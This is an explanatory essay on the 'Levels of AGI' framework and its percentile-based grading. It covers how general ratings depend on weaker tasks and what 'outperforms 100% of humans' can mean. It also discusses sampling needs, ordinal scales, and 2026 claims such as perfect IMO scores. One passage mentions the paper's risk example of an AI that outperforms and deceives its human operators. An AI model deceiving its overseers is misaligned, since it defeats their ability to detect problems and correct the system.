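# Grading AI by the share of people it outperforms, and the single superhuman level at the top

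## How the levels of AGI grade a system

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that could match people at most tasks, unlike a program that can only play chess or transcribe speech. Mark Gubrud used the phrase in a 1997 paper on military technology, and Shane Legg and Ben Goertzel made it common among computer scientists from 2001 on. It has no agreed definition. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines it as systems that outperform people at "most economically valuable work", while Legg defines it as AI that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do. In 2023 Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued that the chatbots of that year already qualified because they could attempt so many kinds of task.

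In late 2023, Legg and seven other researchers at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, suggested a way around the disagreement. *Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) replaced the single threshold with a series of levels. A system's level depends on how well it does a task compared with people, and on how wide a range of tasks it does that well. The top level, "Superhuman", includes every system that outperforms all humans.

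### Why a ladder

Morris and colleagues think a hundred AI experts would give a hundred related but different definitions of AGI. Their levels can accommodate many of these definitions. The one from Agüera y Arcas and Norvig fits the first level, Legg's fits the second, and the one in OpenAI's charter fits the fourth. On this view, some people who disagree about whether AGI has arrived agree about what the machines can do but use "AGI" to mean different levels.

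*Levels of AGI* also uses several levels because the risks are likely to change as systems improve. It associates economic disruption and job losses with general systems that perform like experts, and most concerns about human extinction with the two levels above that. Some risks should shrink at higher levels, since better systems make fewer simple mistakes. A single "AGI" threshold would hide this progression from policymakers.

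Morris and colleagues modeled their levels of AGI on the Levels of Driving Automation from SAE International, an engineering standards body. They credit that scale, which runs from 0 (no automation) to 5 (the car needs no driver), with making debates about policy and progress clearer. The AGI levels also run from 0 to 5, but they describe how well a system performs compared with people, while the driving levels describe how much of the work the car takes over. Morris and colleagues rate autonomy on a separate scale, because people may choose to keep a very capable system under close control.

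A few of the paper's principles limit what counts towards a grade. Only results matter, so a system need not think as people do or be conscious. Demonstrating an ability is enough, even if the system has not been deployed. Physical skills such as cooking widen a system's range, but AGI does not require them.

### The grid

The grades rest on percentiles. A percentile is the share of some group of people who score below a given performance:

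percentile = 100 × (people in the group who score below the system) ÷ (people in the group)

A system that translates a text better than 150 out of 200 translators is at the 75th percentile of those translators. The people in the comparison are the reference group, and the choice of group matters as much as the system's score. Morris and colleagues choose adults who have the skill being tested. For writing in English, for example, they would compare a system only with adults who are literate and fluent in English.

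The rows of the grid show performance, which is how well a system does a task compared with people. The two columns, narrow and general, show generality, which is the range of tasks on which the system reaches a given level of performance. A narrow system has a clearly scoped task or set of tasks. A general one covers a wide range of non-physical tasks, including metacognitive tasks, which involve managing one's own thinking, such as learning a new skill or noticing when to ask for help.

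| Level | Threshold | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | none | calculator software, compilers | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small online jobs for pay |
| 1: Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | SHRDLU, a rule-based program of 1971 | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini (2023 versions) |
| 2: Competent | at least 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa, IBM's Watson | not yet achieved |
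| 3: Expert | at least 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, the image generator DALL-E 2 | not yet achieved |
| 4: Exceptional (at first "Virtuoso") | at least 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue (chess), AlphaGo (Go) | not yet achieved |
| 5: Superhuman | outperforms 100% of humans | AlphaFold (protein structures), AlphaZero and Stockfish (chess) | artificial superintelligence (ASI), not yet achieved |

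In this scheme, ASI means a general system at Level 5. Morris and colleagues think Level 2 in the general column, "Competent AGI", best matches most earlier definitions of AGI. The label "Emerging AGI" is therefore slightly misleading, because a system with that label has the breadth but is not yet AGI in the ordinary sense.

Level 1 compares a system with an unskilled person and sets no percentile. Levels 2 to 4 compare it with skilled adults, and Level 5 compares it with "humans", with no mention of skill. A system that beats fewer than half of skilled adults is therefore still at Level 1, Emerging, even if it far outperforms every beginner.

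Morris and colleagues use example systems to illustrate the levels, and they call the placement of these systems approximate. They rate DALL-E 2 as Expert because it makes better pictures than "most people are able to draw". By their own rule, the comparison should be with people who can draw, and outperforming most of the general public does not put a system at the 90th percentile of illustrators. DALL-E 2 may still be Expert, but their reason doesn't establish that. They also note that it may be only Competent in practice, because most users find it hard to write prompts that bring out its best work.

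The thresholds have stayed the same through the paper's later versions. *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2024), the version that appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in July 2024, keeps the comparison with self-driving cars in the body but drops it from the abstract, which instead presents the framework as "a common language" for comparing models. A September 2025 revision renamed Level 4 from "Virtuoso" to "Exceptional", which Morris and colleagues think describes it better. It also rates fully self-driving cars more cautiously, as "Level 4 or 5" narrow AI, where the preprint expected Level 5.

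### From ten percentiles to one rating

Rating a narrow system takes one comparison, but a general system has a percentile for each task, and these usually differ. The paper rates a general system by the *minimum* performance it reaches on *most* tasks. A Competent AGI must reach at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most cognitive tasks, though it may do far better on some.

Take an invented system that faces ten tasks. The last column assumes that the system is nowhere worse than an unskilled person.

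| Task | Reference group | Percentile | Level on this task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playing chess | chess players | 100 | Superhuman |
| Solving algebra problems | adults who know algebra | 99.4 | Exceptional |
| Writing a short program | programmers | 95 | Expert |
| Translating a news story | translators | 93 | Expert |
| Writing a short essay | literate, fluent adults | 91 | Expert |
| Summarising a contract | lawyers | 72 | Competent |
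| Reading a chart | adults who use charts at work | 64 | Competent |
| Working out what a character in a story believes | adult readers | 55 | Competent |
| Knowing when to ask for help | office workers | 38 | Emerging |
| Learning a new card game from its rules | card players | 20 | Emerging |

The first step is to count the tasks on which the system reaches each level or better. It reaches Emerging on all ten, Competent on eight, Expert on five, Exceptional on two and Superhuman on one.

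The grade then depends on what "most" means. If it means more than half, the system needs six tasks out of ten to reach a level. Eight tasks reach Competent and only five reach Expert, so the system is a Competent AGI. Requiring eight in ten gives the same grade, but requiring nine lowers it to Emerging AGI, because only eight tasks clear the 50th percentile.

The ten percentiles average about 73, which would be comfortably Competent, but the rule doesn't average scores, so brilliant chess does not make up for poor learning. Raising the algebra score from 99.4 to 100 would not change the overall rating, while raising "knowing when to ask for help" from 38 to 50 would make the system a Competent AGI even under the nine-in-ten rule. A general rating therefore depends mostly on a system's weaker tasks, apart from any the rule allows it to fail.

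A system's level also depends on which tasks are tested. Suppose the testers add ten more board games, all of which the system plays at least as well as the median player. The share of tasks on which it reaches Competent rises from 8 of 10 to 18 of 20, or nine in ten, so it gains a level even though its abilities haven't changed.

### What the authors left open

Morris and colleagues do not choose among these rules. They "hesitate to specify" what share of tasks a system must pass, but they expect it to be very high and probably short of 100%, because individual people also have uneven abilities and still count as generally intelligent. The nine-in-ten reading of the invented system therefore seems closer to their intention than the bare majority, though this is only weak evidence.

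"Levels of AGI" proposes no standard set of tasks for grading systems. It recommends a broad benchmark that covers language, mathematics, spatial reasoning, social skill, learning and creativity, with open-ended tasks that resemble things people value doing. Since nobody can list every task a general system might face, it recommends that testers keep adding new ones. Testers can deny a system a level by finding tasks that people can typically do and the system can't. The preprint asked for "several" such tasks, but the 2025 revision leaves the number out. Read literally, the revision would let one or two failures deny a system a level, which fits poorly with the paper's position that the share of tasks a system must pass is probably below 100%.

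The paper leaves open whether some tasks are compulsory, though it gives metacognitive tasks as the likely candidates. Elsewhere it calls metacognitive abilities "key prerequisites" for generality, so one might have expected a firm yes. The invented system's two worst tasks are both metacognitive, and if those were compulsory, it would be an Emerging AGI under any rule about shares.

The last gap concerns the tools people work with, such as calculators, search engines and now AI assistants. Morris and colleagues leave undecided whether the people in the reference group may use them, and think the answer may depend on the task. For example, they think the safety of a self-driving car shouldn't be compared with that of a driver without any modern safety aids, because real drivers have those aids. The invented system's 95th percentile in programming might fall to the 45th if the programmers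 in the reference group had a coding assistant. That would leave seven Competent tasks out of ten, so under the eight-in-ten rule the system would drop a level even though it hadn't changed.

Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel object that the grid's columns treat generality as binary, either narrow or general, and they propose five levels of it for AI agents. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of such schemes, sets the two side by side. The objection seems fair, because Morris and colleagues define generality as a range of tasks, which can vary in width, but give it only two values. In practice, the distinctions that a finer scale would make depend on the share of tasks required for a rating, which is unstated. A system that is Competent at 60% of tasks and one that is Competent at 85% may get the same rating, or ratings a level apart, depending on that share.

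### Where the systems of 2025 and 2026 stand

As of September 2023, Morris and colleagues judged ChatGPT, Google's Bard and Meta's Llama 2 to be Competent at a few tasks, such as short essays and simple coding, and Emerging at most others, such as mathematics and factual accuracy. They therefore rated the chatbots Emerging AGI overall. The 2025 revision of their paper keeps these ratings, still dated 2023, and includes none for newer models.

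Later writers have mostly repeated the rating. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, write that the systems of about 2024 reach only Emerging AGI on this scheme. Their examples include "ChatGPT4.5", a model that the 2023 paper could not have rated. *AGI*, an undated briefing by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, cites work up to May 2025 and also places ChatGPT and Gemini at Emerging, below the median skilled person in most domains. Both rely on the 2023 paper and add no measurements, so they are only weak evidence that the rating was still accurate.

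*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues), a newer report also from Google DeepMind that first appeared in June 2026, uses "AGI" for what the ladder calls Competent AGI, meaning roughly median human performance on most cognitive tasks. Its bar for ASI is higher than Level 5, since an ASI must beat large groups of experts. Genewein and colleagues describe current models as "already superhuman in many respects (but not yet general enough)", so they expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks from the start. Legg and Allan Dafoe, two of the eight people who wrote the original paper, also signed this report.

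On the grid, that puts the models of 2026 at Emerging AGI, the same level as the chatbots of 2023. This is strange, because mathematics was one of the paper's two examples of what chatbots did poorly. The recent achievements that Genewein and colleagues list include a proof about the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, and hundreds of mathematical manuscripts that an AI produced in one batch, many of them in a form that a computer can check. But a general rating depends on the weaker tasks, so a broad system stays at Emerging AGI if it falls short of the median on too many tasks, whatever it can do on the rest. The 2026 report gives no list of tasks or percentiles to support its remark, and it describes a detailed discussion of levels as outside its scope. Someone who counted tasks and required only a bare majority might well rate the models Competent.

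Attempts to put numbers on newer systems have used other scales. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) scores GPT-4 at 27% and GPT-5 at 57% on the way to human-level general intelligence, and calls the profile of current systems "jagged", with great strengths next to severe weaknesses. GPT-5's 57% does not mean that it outperforms 57% of people, so the score cannot be converted into a level. The paper also describes "capability contortions", in which a system uses a strength to cover for a weakness, for example by looking things up because its memory is poor. This is a problem for grading by counting tasks. Under the 2023 principles, which consider only results, the workaround earns full marks for as long as it works, but a fixed list of tasks cannot show whether it would work on the next one.

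The most direct successor to the ladder is the measurement plan in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper co-signed by three of the 2023 paper's eight authors. It divides cognition into ten faculties, including memory, reasoning, attention and social cognition. Testers would give the same tasks to the AI system and a large sample of people, then find the system's percentile on each faculty. The plan fills some of the gaps in the 2023 paper. It lists what to test, though it does not yet provide the tests, and it requires people and the AI system to work under the same conditions, including the same access to external tools. It also replaces the single grade with a profile, so a weak faculty stays visible.

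But the reference group is different. Burnell and colleagues want a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, while the 2023 paper uses adults with the relevant skill. For specialised work, the two can give very different percentiles. Suppose one adult in a hundred can program, and a system writes better code than every non-programmer and half of the programmers. Out of 1,000 adults, it beats the 990 who cannot program and 5 of the 10 who can, which puts it at the 99.5th percentile of the sample but the 50th percentile of programmers. The first figure would suggest Level 4 and the second is the bottom edge of Level 2, so a percentile from one of these profiles does not translate directly to the 2023 grid.

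No such percentiles exist yet. Burnell and colleagues publish profiles only of hypothetical systems, and they judge existing benchmarks insufficient for rating real ones. They write that the largest gaps in the benchmarks are in metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. The 2023 paper treats metacognition and learning as essential to generality, so the evidence is thinnest on generality, the question that keeps current models at Emerging.

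## Who counts among the "100 percent of humans"

In the top threshold of the 2023 ladder, "outperforms 100% of humans", the word "humans" might mean everyone who took a particular test, everyone alive, or everyone who has ever lived. Although 100% leaves no fraction to argue about, the same system can meet the threshold on one reading and miss it on another.

### Skilled adults or everybody

The grid compares systems at Levels 2 to 4 with "skilled adults" and systems at Level 5 with "humans". But in the accompanying text, Morris and colleagues write that percentiles at every level above Emerging refer to adults who have the relevant skill, which, read literally, includes Level 5.

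For most tasks, the choice of comparison group hardly affects whether a system counts as superhuman. If a system writes better code than all 10 programmers among 1,000 adults, it also writes better code than the 990 who can't program. The choice can matter much more at the lower levels, as it did for the system at the 99.5th percentile of all adults but the 50th percentile of programmers.

A child prodigy could break the agreement, since children are humans but not adults. Tasks that nobody can do break it more seriously. Morris and colleagues suggest that an ASI might decode thoughts from brain signals or communicate with animals, and they count such abilities as outperforming all humans by definition. No adult has these skills, so the group of skilled adults is empty and the percentile is zero divided by zero. If the group is "humans", everyone scores zero and an AI with the ability outperforms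 them all. The wider wording therefore lets abilities that no person has into Level 5.

Some unimpressive systems also meet the standard of outperforming 100 percent of humans. A pocket calculator multiplies faster and more accurately than anyone, and Morris and colleagues place calculator software at Level 0 only because they don't count it as AI.

### Which best person

A system outperforms everyone in a group exactly when it outperforms the best person in the group. The readings of "100% of humans" therefore come down to different candidates for that person. In chess, they would be these:

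| Reading | Whom the system must beat | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Best person tested | the strongest player who took part in the test | a weak field makes the test easy |
| Best person living | the strongest player in the world today | the bar moves when players improve, retire or die |
| Best person ever | the strongest player in history | the dead can't take a new test |
| Best person with tools | the strongest player with a computer at hand | the answer depends on which tools the rules allow |

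Morris and colleagues seem to have living people in mind. They rate AlphaFold as superhuman because it predicts protein structures better than "the world's top scientists". But they also expect an ASI to work at a level that "no human can match", which might include people who never took up the subject or haven't been born yet. Comparing a system with living people is more practical, but the system could then drop from Level 5 to Level 4 without changing, because one gifted teenager overtook it. By contrast, one teenager would barely move the 99th percentile of a million players.

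If people may use any tool, including the system being tested, no system can reach the top level, because anyone with access to it can copy its answers and tie with it. Comparing AI with people who use tools therefore requires a list of permitted tools, and the grade depends on that list. For example, a chess program from 1997 might beat an unaided champion but lose to a schoolchild using a chess program on a modern phone.

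The equal-tools rule in the 2026 measurement plan settles part of this question. Burnell and colleagues want to test each AI system with its built-in tools, though they admit that this can spoil a test. If a system can search the internet, a quiz on historical events measures how well it searches rather than what it remembers, and the same is true for people who can search. The rule works for search engines and calculators, but it doesn't settle what to do when the most useful tool is another AI system.

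For a general system, the meaning of "100 percent of humans" also depends on whether the best human has to be one person. Suppose each of ten tasks has a different specialist who beats the system at that task and loses to it at the other nine, while everyone else loses at all ten. In one sense the system outperforms 100% of humans, because it beats each person overall, winning at least nine of the ten tasks. But it doesn't outperform everyone on any single task.

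The second way of counting fits the paper better, since its percentiles are for individual tasks and a general rating requires a minimum performance on most of them. An ASI would then have to beat the best translator at translation, the best programmer at programming, and so on. No one person is the best at all these tasks, so this is far harder than being better overall than any one person. It is still easier than beating everyone at everything, because the system may fail some tasks and leave some people unbeaten at them. IBM's web explainer *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* sets the bar higher, with an ASI that vastly exceeds any human being "across any task".

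For some purposes, the relevant comparison is with the people supervising an AI rather than with the best human. When Morris and colleagues discuss extinction risk, their example is an AI that outperforms its human operators on a broad range of tasks and might deceive them. A system could outperform the dozen people who supervise it while thousands of specialists elsewhere could still detect its deception, so the danger could arise well before the system beats the best person alive.

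### How the bar rises with the size of the group

Suppose a tester settles on living people without tools. The bar still depends on how many of them there are.

Say that skill at some task follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, and measure it in standard deviations, the usual unit of spread. The 99th percentile then lies 2.33 standard deviations above the average, whether the group has a thousand members or a million. The best member of the group is another matter. More people means more chances of an extreme talent, so the expected skill of the best person keeps climbing. A good approximation is

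expected best of *n* people ≈ the skill level that a share 0.56/*n* of the population exceeds

which gives these values:

| People in the group | Expected best, in standard deviations above the average |
|---|---|
| 100 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 |
| 8 billion | 6.4 |

The last row is unreliable because real skills may not follow the bell curve that far out. The general pattern is more reliable. Each tenfold increase in the size of the group raises the top score by roughly half a standard deviation or a little more, and the score keeps rising as the group grows.

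A system that performs 4 standard deviations above the average has about a 97% chance of beating everyone in a random group of 1,000, which would make it superhuman when measured against that group. In a group of a million, about 32 people would be better, so the system would be at Level 4.

This also means that Level 5 sets a different bar for different tasks. If a million people practise one task and only a thousand practise another, and talent has the same spread in both, the champions will be about 4.9 and 3.2 standard deviations above the mean. A performance at 3.5 would then be superhuman at the less popular task, while about 230 people could beat it at the popular one. The example is simplified, since real fields also differ in training and prize money, but those differences probably raise the bar further for popular tasks. A superhuman result on an obscure task, or on one that researchers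 invented for the test, is weaker evidence of ability than one in a field where millions of people have been trying to win.

### How many opponents a tester needs

Testers rarely have access to everyone who has a skill, so they take a sample. Suppose a tester picks *n* people at random and the system beats all of them. If a share *p* of the whole group were better than the system, the chance of picking *n* people without meeting one of these would be

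(1 − *p*)ⁿ

A tester who wants 95% confidence can rule out any *p* for which that chance falls below 5%. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This result is called the rule of three. Beating all 100 people tested therefore shows only that at most about 3% of the group are better, which isn't enough to establish the 99th percentile.

| Level | Largest share who may be better | Opponents needed if the system beats them all |
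|---|---|---|
| 2: Competent | 50% | 5 |
| 3: Expert | 10% | 29 |
| 4: Exceptional | 1% | 299 |
| 5: Superhuman | none | 95% of the whole group |

The last row needs a separate calculation because 3/*n* never reaches zero. Suppose exactly one person in a group of a million is better than the system. A tester who tests *n* people from the group at random will miss her with probability 1 − *n*/1,000,000, and has to test 950,000 people to bring that probability down to 5%.

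These numbers are minimums because they hold only if a single contest shows who is better and the system never loses. In practice, people have bad days and AI systems give different answers to the same question. With one loss, the limit rises from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, so certifying the 99th percentile takes roughly 470 people. A system fails to reach Level 5 if even one person really is better.

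The evidence for Level 5 comes from matches with known champions, not from sampling people. Chess players, for example, have already ranked themselves through huge numbers of games, so a tester only has to invite the top player. A win over the champion then counts as evidence about everyone the champion outranks, on the assumption that a player who usually loses to the champion would also lose to the system. That assumption seems safe in most cases, though a weaker player who had found an unusual flaw in the program could be an exception.

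An ASI would have to beat the best person at most cognitive tasks, but for most of those tasks nobody knows who the best person is. Nobody has identified the world's best summariser of contracts, for example, or the person with the surest sense of when to ask for help. A sample would have to include nearly everybody to be sure of including these people, so it is hard to see how anyone could confirm that a system had beaten them. The alternative is to declare that a system qualifies without measuring it.

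*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of competing definitions of AGI, gives the ladder only partial marks on one criterion because the step from percentiles to levels "requires further specification". This is a minor problem for Levels 2 to 4, which lack only a test and a few hundred suitable people, but a more serious one for Level 5, where nobody has specified the comparison group.

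### What a representative sample can place

The March 2026 protocol from Burnell and colleagues is the closest thing to a sampling plan for the ladder. It compares an AI system with people on ten faculties: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, executive functions (such as planning and resisting impulses), problem solving and social cognition. Burnell and colleagues want the tasks kept private, so that no system can have seen the answers in training, and audited by an independent party. They want some tasks to be easy for people and hard for AI systems, and others to test the limits of human ability.

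Burnell and colleagues limit the sample to adults who finished secondary school as a compromise between covering the full range of human ability and predicting performance in real situations, which often call for knowledge people learn at school. The sample is reasonable for finding a median, but it falls short of "100% of humans" because it leaves out children and adults who did not finish secondary school.

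Burnell and colleagues don't fix the sample size. With 1,000 people, the protocol could easily separate a system below the median from one above it, and it could do a decent job at the 99th percentile. If scores follow a bell curve, the 99th-percentile score in a sample that size falls between about 2.1 and 2.5 standard deviations above the mean nine times in ten. The top score varies much more, falling between about 2.75 and 3.9 nine times in ten, so whether a system beats "everyone" depends heavily on who was in the sample.

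Burnell and colleagues recognize this problem. They consider requiring a system to match the sample's maximum on every faculty, and note in a footnote that the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify. Their strongest example is instead a system at the 99th percentile on all ten faculties. They write that such a system could match almost anyone in the sample, but that its testers would need to look further before drawing conclusions, because no practical sample is likely to capture the full scope of human ability. The caption of the figure showing this example describes a system that outperforms the sample maximum, while the text says the same figure shows the 99th percentile. In a sample of 1,000, those two thresholds are about 0.9 standard deviations apart.

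Specialised skills are harder to place. If one adult in a hundred can program, a tester needs to sample about 30,000 adults to find the 299 programmers required for Level 4. A random sample of any practical size will almost certainly miss the best translator in the world. The protocol can therefore place a system's broad faculties anywhere from the bottom of the distribution to roughly the 99th percentile of educated adults, but it can't show that a system has reached Level 5.

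*A Definition of AGI* avoids sampling by scoring AI against a single imagined person, a "well-educated adult". This target is much easier to state, but a system that fully met it would have no percentile, because a percentile requires a distribution of people. The score would also not show how many real people were better than the system.

There isn't much to report since March. With the paper, Burnell and colleagues launched a contest on Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions, to build the tests their plan needs. *Gubernaut* (2026), a paper on software that regulates an AI agent's simulated emotions, sorts the software's effects by the same ten faculties and presents two of them as measured. Its experiments compare the agent with and without the software, so they don't rank the agent against people.

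A different comparison with people played a part in the AGI claims of September 2026. That month Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that Huang gave no definition or test, and that no generally accepted test exists. The evidence it collects includes results on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive environments where the player must work out the goal without instructions. Astra used fewer actions than the median human baseline on 96% of the levels.

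That is a strong result, but it concerns the median, so it bears on Level 2 and is little evidence about the highest levels. These environments are also new to the people who play them, so even the best human score would come from someone with hardly any practice. Astra's overall score also depended on the software around the model, rising from 62.7% with the standard setup to 99.9% with one that preserved the model's reasoning between requests. Burnell and colleagues anticipated this kind of problem, since testing whole systems means grading the model and its software together.

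### Deep Blue at Level 4, Stockfish at Level 5

The placement of game programs in the grid is the best available clue to what Morris and colleagues meant by the top threshold, but it is puzzling. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. AlphaGo beat the leading Go professional Lee Sedol in 2016 and the top-ranked Ke Jie in 2017. Yet the grid puts both programs at Level 4 and reserves Level 5 for AlphaZero and Stockfish. IBM lists its Deep Blue among the systems that "ostensibly outperform all humans".

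Morris and colleagues don't explain the split. They based the placements in their 2023 version on the literature or on experience with the systems, so the placements may not be very precise. Still, the four programs are a fair test of the readings.

Comparing a system with the best person tested, or the best person living at the time, doesn't explain why Deep Blue is at Level 4. Kasparov was the obvious candidate for both in 1997, and Deep Blue won the match. Using the best person ever might explain it, since today's strongest players have trained with far better programs and might well beat the 1997 machine. But it doesn't explain why the AlphaGo of 2017 is also at Level 4, since top professionals could not beat it. Allowing tools would explain Deep Blue's level, because a player with a modern program would beat it. But she could also draw with Stockfish by copying its moves, so Stockfish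 would no longer belong at Level 5.

All four programs do fit a stricter reading of "no human can match", in which no person can beat a superhuman program even once on equal terms. Deep Blue lost one of its six games against Kasparov in 1997, and AlphaGo lost one of five against Lee. No person has a realistic chance against the Stockfish of 2023, and AlphaZero's published matches were all against other programs, so they include no human win. But this rule is strange, because a player who wins four games out of five has plainly outperformed the opponent, and AlphaZero would pass partly because its developers never published a match against a person.

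Morris and colleagues seem more likely to have simply put the weaker programs one row below the stronger ones. Stockfish and AlphaZero are further above the best people than Deep Blue was, and the rows may reflect that. But the written threshold doesn't capture this difference, because a program that narrowly outperforms the best player and one that never loses to anyone both outperform 100% of humans.

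The choice of task can matter even more than the choice of people. IBM's Watson defeated the champions Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and IBM includes it in the same list as Deep Blue. Morris and colleagues place it at Level 2, with Siri and Alexa. No definition of "humans" can explain a gap of three levels. Most likely, IBM was grading the machine that won a quiz show, while Morris and colleagues were grading question-answering in general, or the business software that IBM later sold under the same name.

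## Why a percentile stops at the best human

Morris and colleagues base their levels on percentiles, and a percentile cannot rise further once a system has passed the best person in the group. No wording of Level 5 could therefore show how far a chess program is ahead of the best player.

The percentile of a score *x* is F(*x*), the share of the reference group who score below *x*. F never falls as *x* rises, because a higher score has at least as many people below it. F also never exceeds 1, because it is a share of the group. If the best person's score is *M*, any score above *M* has the whole group below it, so F(*x*) = 1, the 100th percentile, for every *x* greater than *M*.

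Suppose 1,000 people take a test, and the top two score 100 and 96. Four AI systems then take the same test.

| Test-taker | Score | People who score lower | Percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 97 | 999 | 99.9 |
| Best person | 100 | 999 | 99.9 |
| System B | 101 | 1,000 | 100 |
| System C | 150 | 1,000 | 100 |
| System D | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 |

System B beats the best person by one point and System D beats her by 9,900, but both are at the 100th percentile. That percentile shows only that a system scored more than 100. A percentile of 99.9 is much more informative here, because the score must be above 96 and no higher than 100.

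Enlarging the group helps only until a system outperforms everyone in it. If a woman who scores 120 joins, System B drops to the 99.9th percentile, but C and D still tie. Testers could add older AI systems to the group, which would eventually separate C from D, but the result would no longer be a comparison with humans. They could also estimate how rare a score of 150 would be in a far larger population, but they would have to guess the shape of the curve at scores no person has reached.

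### Counting people instead of measuring distance

The table has a second tie, this one inside the human range. System A scored 97 and the best person scored 100, yet both are at the 99.9th percentile because nobody scored between them. In general, two performances get different percentiles only if somebody's score lies between them or equals the lower one. The difference between their percentiles therefore depends on how many people are in that gap. Nobody scored above the best person, so all performances above that score get the same percentile.

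Where many people have similar scores, a small improvement can raise a system's percentile a lot. If 300 of the 1,000 people scored 61, a system that improved from 60 to 62 would climb 30 percentile points, while one that improved from 96.5 to 100 would not climb at all.

The psychologist S. S. Stevens gave a general account of this in a 1946 paper, "On the Theory of Scales of Measurement". He sorted scales into four types, all of which appear in a single road race, according to how much someone can change the numbers without losing the information in them.

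| Type of scale | Example from a race | Changes that do no harm | What the numbers can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | number on a runner's shirt | any relabelling | whether two runners are the same |
| Ordinal | finishing place | any change that keeps the order | who was ahead |
| Interval | time of day at the finish line | multiplying by a positive number, adding any number | how one gap compares with another |
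| Ratio | time taken to run the race | multiplying by a positive number | how many times longer one run took |

A ratio scale has a true zero, and an interval scale doesn't. A four-hour run takes twice as long as a two-hour run, but finishing at noon isn't "twice" finishing at 6 a.m., because the clock's starting point is a convention. Finishing places have neither a true zero nor equal gaps between them. The winner is first whether she wins by a second or by twenty minutes.

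Stevens listed percentiles among the statistics that make sense for ordinal data, because a percentile depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose a system scores *x*, and let *g* be any rescaling that keeps higher scores higher. A person scores below *x* exactly when her rescaled score is below *g*(*x*), so the same people score below the system after the rescaling, and its percentile does not change.

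If five people score 10, 50, 80, 90 and 100, a system that scores 85 beats three of them, which puts it at the 60th percentile. Squaring every score gives the people 100, 2,500, 6,400, 8,100 and 10,000 and the system 7,225, so it still beats three of the five. But the gap between the first two people, which was wider than the gap between the second and third (40 points against 30), is now narrower (2,400 against 3,900). Since the percentile is the same in both versions, it can't contain information about which gap is really wider.

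Percentiles don't measure the distance between two systems anywhere on the scale. This is easy to overlook in the human range, where there are usually enough people between two systems to give them different percentiles, and the difference looks like a distance. At the superhuman level there are no people between two systems, so both get the same percentile.

A percentile is a ratio scale for the number of people a system outperforms. A system at the 80th percentile outperforms twice as many people as one at the 40th, but it is not necessarily twice as good.

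The same caution applies to the level numbers. Going from Competent to Expert means outperforming another 40 of every 100 skilled adults, and going from Expert to Exceptional means outperforming nine more, but neither figure measures how much the system must improve. If AI took three years to go from Level 2 to Level 3, it would be a mistake to expect Level 4 in another three years just because each step is one level.

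Publishing raw scores instead of percentiles would separate Systems B, C and D, but it wouldn't by itself show how much they differ. System D's 10,000 is a hundred times the best person's 100, but if the tester reports base-10 logarithms, the scores become 4 and 2, and System D's is only twice as high. Both scales rank everyone identically. To prefer one, the tester needs a reason to think that its points mark equal amounts of something, such as questions answered or hours saved. Even then, the scale measures questions or hours, and may not measure ability.

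Statisticians still disagree with parts of Stevens's scheme, mainly his view that averaging ordinal scores is strictly illegitimate. This dispute doesn't affect the argument here, which relies only on the fact that rescaling scores doesn't change percentiles.

### Three ceilings

An AI system can get the best possible result for different reasons, and the remedy depends on the reason.

| Ceiling | What has run out | Example | Remedy |
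|---|---|---|---|
| Scale ceiling | people to outrank | scores of 101, 150 and 10,000 all at the 100th percentile | report something other than a percentile |
| Test ceiling | harder questions | full marks at a mathematics contest | set harder questions |
| Task ceiling | better ways to do the task | perfect play in checkers | none, unless the task changes |

The 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) shows how low a test's ceiling can be. The IMO is a yearly contest for people under 20, with six problems worth 42 points in total. That July, seven of the 666 contestants in Shanghai scored 42, according to the official scoreboard cited in The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest*. A perfect score therefore outperforms 659 of 666 contestants, or 98.9%. An AI with superhuman mathematical ability would only tie with the top seven. Measured against this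 group, it would miss the 99th percentile that the ladder requires for Level 4 and would rate as Expert.

If one of the seven contestants with full marks had lost a point, the same perfect score would have beaten 660 of 666 contestants, or 99.1%, and earned Level 4. Comparing it with skilled adults, the ladder's own reference group, would give a different percentage, but a perfect score would still tie with every other perfect score.

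Two Chinese companies have claimed perfect scores at the IMO: Huawei for its system Celia, and the social media company Xiaohongshu, known in English as RedNote, for its model dots-note-3.0. According to the companies, AI developers received the problems only after the contestants had finished, and had to submit their solutions within a time limit. RedNote also says that no human intervened and that the IMO's organisers graded the solutions. The grading matters because an olympiad solution is a full proof, and a missing step loses points.

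The three news reports show no sign of official confirmation, and none quotes the organisers on either result. Chen (2026), in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, presents RedNote's score as a fact but cites only a post on the model's website. The Standard and Infostart's *Az AI megnyerte a matematikai diákolimpiát* (2026) attribute the scores to the companies. RedNote's claim is somewhat the stronger of the two, because RedNote names an outside grader who could contradict it. RedNote also promised to release the model openly, which would let others test it, though the problems are now public and a model could have seen their solutions.

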